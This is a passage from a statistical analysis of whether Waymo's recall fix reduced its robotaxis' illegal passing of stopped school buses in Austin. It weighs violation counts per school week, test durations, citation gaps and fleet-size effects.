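A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take far longer. The margin of error on a count of k deaths is about 1.96/√k, so the count would have to reach about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

At two million miles a week, Waymo would cover 275 million miles in about 2.6 years and 8.8 billion in about 85 years. A bigger fleet would shorten both periods, but the calculation assumes that the cars stay the same, and Waymo keeps changing their software. The August 2025 release was in wide use for about seven weeks, or roughly 14 million miles, before Waymo began to replace it. Even if nobody had died over that distance, it would rule out only death rates more than about 20 times the human rate. If Waymo's account of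 the defect is right, the behaviour first appeared with the August release, so the 100 million miles its cars had driven by July 2025 could not have revealed the defect.

Crashes with injuries are much more common than deaths, so Waymo has driven enough miles for useful comparisons of injury crash rates. Regulators can't wait for enough children to be hit beside school buses to measure how often that happens, so they have to rely on violations instead, as NASA could have relied on burnt O-rings.

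### Testing the claim that the fix worked

Checking a fix takes much less operating time when the failure was frequent than when it was rare. If violations used to occur independently at a rate of r per week, the rule of three says that about 3/r weeks without one is enough to reject that rate at the 5% level. At 1.5 violations a week, that is two weeks.

Only weeks when school buses are running count, though. After Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November, Austin had no reported violations for exactly two weeks, but the second was Thanksgiving week, when school buses run little or not at all. At the old rate, there is a 22% chance of one school week without a violation. Someone who counted both calendar weeks could have concluded on 30 November that the fix had passed its test at the 5% level. The next violation came on 1 December, the first Monday after the holiday.

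The table lists the reported violations in Austin and the approximate school weeks, excluding the main holidays. *Austin leaders urge drivers to be cautious as school starts for Austin* (Aldis, 2026) puts the start of the new school year in mid-August. The final zero is Waymo's own claim.

| Period | Violations | School weeks | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 19 | 12.6 | 1.5 |
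| 17 November to 16 January | 6 | 6 | 1.0 |
| 19 January to 25 March 2026 | 1 | 8 | 0.1 |
| 26 March to 9 November 2026 | 0 | 21 | 0 |

In the first two months after the fix, the old rate would have produced about nine violations, and there were six. Even if the old rate had not changed, there would have been about a 21% chance of six or fewer, so the drop could easily have been luck.

The software correction may have fixed the defect it targeted, even though violations continued. Waymo tied only 12 citations to that defect, so at least seven of Austin's first 19 violations must have had some other cause, or one Waymo had not identified. Even after a perfect repair, violations of that kind would have continued at about 0.56 a week, which gives an expected 3.3 in six weeks and a 12% chance of six or more. Investigators therefore can't tell from the count whether the repair was useless or perfectly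 fixed one fault among several. They have to find the cause of each violation, as the NTSB did for the one on 12 January.

How strongly a single recurrence counts against a repair depends on what the company claimed. If Waymo claimed that its cars would never again pass a stopped bus, the violation on 1 December refuted that claim. If it claimed only a tenfold reduction, one violation would be unsurprising, since a rate of 0.15 a week gives a 59% chance of at least one in six weeks. One recurrence also lengthens the test needed to rule out the old rate, r, from about 3/r weeks to about 4.7/r, or a little over three school weeks in Austin. Six recurrences are much stronger evidence against the repair, because they are about 300 times more probable if it made no difference than if it cut the rate tenfold.

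Waymo and the district spent four hours in early December testing two of the company's cars with seven school buses. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. Even a flawless result would have offered little reassurance, because such a short test leaves out most of the traffic, road layouts and distractions that the cars encounter on a school morning.

Waymo's record was much better after mid-January. If the reports are complete, there was one violation in about 29 school weeks, compared with about 44 expected at the original rate. The improvement seems to have begun about two months after the recall's software fix, so Waymo's later changes probably contributed more than that fix did.

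Changes in fleet size don't alter this conclusion. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* puts the national fleet at nearly 3,800 in spring 2026, about 24% more than the December recall covered. If Austin's share grew equally fast, the old rate per car would now mean about 1.9 violations a week, and 1.6 clean school weeks would be enough to reject that rate. If Waymo had instead withdrawn four-fifths of its Austin cars, the old rate per car would still have only about a 0.2% chance of producing 21 clean weeks.

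Those 21 weeks rule out rates above about one violation every seven school weeks. A rate just below that would still mean about five violations a year in Austin alone, and more if the fleet grows.

Waymo's claim is also about citations, and a car can illegally pass a stopped school bus without getting one. The first event that Waymo traced to the defect, on 22 September 2025, was detected by the company's own monitoring and led to no citation. Education Week (2026) reported that the Los Angeles school district had no documented violations, but a district without cameras on its buses could have violations that were never documented.

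NHTSA's count appears to include many unpublished incidents. If it includes Austin's first 19 violations, a majority after 17 November would be at least 20 violations, nearly three times the seven with published dates. Even that would not prove the fix had no effect, because there have been almost three times as many school weeks since the fix as in the autumn before it. Twenty violations in 35 weeks would mean the weekly rate had fallen by more than 60%. Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA has marked the total as confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the actual rate. Waymo could settle much of the argument by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars met and how many they passed, for each month and software version.
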